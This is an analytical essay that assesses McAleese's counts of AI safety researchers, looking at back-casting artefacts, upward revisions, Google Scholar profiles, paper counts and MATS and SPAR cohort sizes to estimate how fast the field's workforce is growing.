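A reader of the 2025 post thought the curves for technical organisations and FTEs were starting to flatten, like the top of an S. McAleese replied that he had made the graphs in September, so they left out any organisation founded in the last few months of the year.

The table has 15 technical organisations founded in 2024 and 5 founded in 2025. The 2025 count covers only nine months, but scaling it up to twelve gives about 7, still less than half the 2024 number, so the shorter period explains only part of the fall. Organisations founded in 2023 have 136 FTEs, those founded in 2024 have 83 and those founded in 2025 have 24, so the fall starts earlier when measured in FTEs.

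New organisations are also harder to find. One that started in June 2025 may have had no website by September and would have had little time to hire. Later lists will add more organisations founded in 2025, just as this one added 20 older ones.

The bigger problem is that back-casting gives every organisation its present size from the day it starts, which puts all its hiring in its founding year. Anthropic's 40 FTEs all appear in 2021, including anyone who joined in 2025. The total can only rise when a new organisation starts, and the newest ones are still small, so the curve will nearly always look flat at the end.

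With equal yearly steps, the same table shows increases of 113 FTEs in 2023, 155 in 2024 and 151 in 2025. The 2025 figure subtracts the 25 FTEs at the three closed groups. This steadier growth is no more reliable than the slowdown, because both depend equally on how the model fills in earlier years. Only a second count, made a year later with the same rules, could show whether growth had slowed.

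### What the upward revisions show

The commenter thought McAleese's count could be 50% to 100% too low because McAleese had revised his counts for past years upward. For 2016, for example, he raised the number of technical researchers from under 50 to over 100.

The table shows that little of that rise comes from newly discovered people. The 2025 model puts 108 FTEs in 2016, and only 4 of them belong to organisations missing from the 2022 list (3 at Truthful AI, plus Yampolskiy). With equal yearly steps, the 2016 figure is 33, back under 50. Nearly all of this revision therefore comes from the change in back-casting, so it can't be used to estimate how many people McAleese is missing now.

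The 143 FTEs at newly listed older organisations are better evidence, because these groups existed in 2022 and he left them out. His 2022 technical total should have been about 26% higher if they were half their present size then, or 52% higher if they were already at their present size. If the 2025 list misses people at the same rate, the true number would be between about 760 and 915. The lower end of the commenter's range is therefore possible, though for a different reason.

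This calculation could be off in either direction. Some of the people at those organisations may have been in the "Other" row in 2022, which would make the old gap smaller. McAleese also searched more thoroughly the second time. But the calculation covers only missing organisations, and his figures for the big AI companies may also be far too low.

### Profiles and papers

Some indicators don't depend on McAleese's lists of organisations. One is the number of people who describe themselves as working on AI governance in their Google Scholar profiles. He found about 45 in 2022 and over 300 in 2025, which is growth of at least 88% a year.

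That is close to the 78% annual growth between his non-technical totals, but the match is weak evidence for that rate because the number of profiles can rise quickly without anyone starting a new job. A professor who has studied technology law for a decade can add the label in a minute, and has more reason to now that universities and governments are interested in the subject. People also seldom delete labels when they change fields.

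Growth estimates based on publication counts differ even more. ETO found that AI safety research grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023, or about 33% a year, using a broad definition that includes about 45,000 articles. In the language-model classification of papers at the three main machine learning conferences, the number of safety papers rose from 48 in 2022 to 744 in 2025, or about 150% a year. Part of that growth came from the conferences accepting nearly two and a half times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, but safety's share of the papers also rose, from 1.0% to 6.1%.

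In the comments on his 2022 post, McAleese cited *Understanding AI alignment research*, which found that the number of Alignment Forum posts and preprints on alignment grew from fewer than 20 in 2017 to over 400 in 2022, or more than 80% a year. But the Forum only opened in 2018, so some of the growth probably came from researchers who had previously shared the same ideas elsewhere. McAleese added that Forum posts had grown much faster than preprints.

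The number of papers can grow faster than the number of researchers. Researchers may each write more papers, or papers may have more co-authors. Some people who used to study how to fool image classifiers now study how to fool chatbots, and a paper classifier may count only the newer work as AI safety. The workforce seems unlikely to have grown by anything like 150% a year.

The conference data suggest that McAleese's lists miss growth outside known safety organisations. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with full text available, only 150 had an identifiable link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 5 of 9 in 2019. The search probably missed some links, but most new safety papers now seem to come from researchers outside the organisations an estimator would think to list.

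Growth also varies by country. According to ETO's *AI safety*, the number of articles with an American author rose by 66% between 2019 and 2024, or about 11% a year, while the number with a Chinese author rose by 365%, or about 36% a year. These figures cover only articles in English. ETO has also changed its data on authors' employers and research fields, as described in *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, so the figures shouldn't be combined with the older series. McAleese's 2025 list has only 45 FTEs in China, and a list with few researchers from the places where research is growing fastest will understate the growth of the whole field.

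### Training programmes

Training programmes publish unusually clear numbers. MATS's *Summer 2022* lists 31 fellows and 7 mentors in the programme's first full-scale cohort, and its *Winter 2023* lists 58 fellows and 17 mentors in the following winter's. The summer cohort grew to 98 fellows and 57 mentors in 2025, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*, and to 120 fellows and 100 mentors in 2026, according to its *Summer 2026*. Between summer 2022 and summer 2026, the number of fellows grew by an average of 40% a year.

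Counting only summer cohorts understates the latest increase. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* (2026) announces the programme's first autumn cohort, part of a move to three cohorts a year. The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), a part-time remote programme, is also expanding. It offered more than 80 projects in autumn 2025, and *SPAR Spring 2026* advertises more than 130, including some in biosecurity, which the programme hadn't covered before.

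*AI safety undervalues founders*, from November 2025, reports faster growth in interest in the field than in jobs. Applications to be a MATS fellow were growing by 80% a year and applications to be a mentor by 120%, but the research talent that MATS deployed was growing by only 25%. The post doesn't explain how MATS measures deployment, and the contrast suits its argument that the field needs more founders. Even so, 25% is the figure closest to what a workforce count tries to measure, and it is near the rates McAleese found for technical research.

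| Indicator | Period | Change | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs, McAleese's totals | 2022–2025 | 277 to 604 | 30% |
| Non-technical FTEs, McAleese's totals | 2022–2025 | 86 to 489 | 78% |
| "AI governance" profiles on Google Scholar | 2022–2025 | 45 to over 300 | at least 88% |
| Safety articles, ETO | 2018–2023 | up 312% | 33% |
| Safety papers at three conferences | 2022–2025 | 48 to 744 | about 150% |
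| Fellows in MATS's summer cohort | 2022–2026 | 31 to 120 | 40% |
| Research talent deployed by MATS | rate given in 2025 | not given | 25% |

The number of training places can grow at a very different rate from the workforce, because it measures a yearly flow rather than a stock. To grow 30% in a year from 604 technical FTEs, the workforce would need about 180 more people, after replacing those who leave. The provisional estimate is that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish technical programmes in 2026. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. If the same share of the 2026 fellows found full-time work in technical safety, they would add 1,600 to 2,000 people and more than triple McAleese's count in one year.

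That is very unlikely. Some fellows already have safety jobs or will attend two programmes, and many will go back to a degree. MATS is also more selective than most programmes and probably places more of its participants in jobs. But if even a quarter of the fellows took new full-time safety jobs, the technical count would roughly double. Asking the 2026 fellows a year later where they work would show how many of those jobs exist and which employers are missing from McAleese's list.
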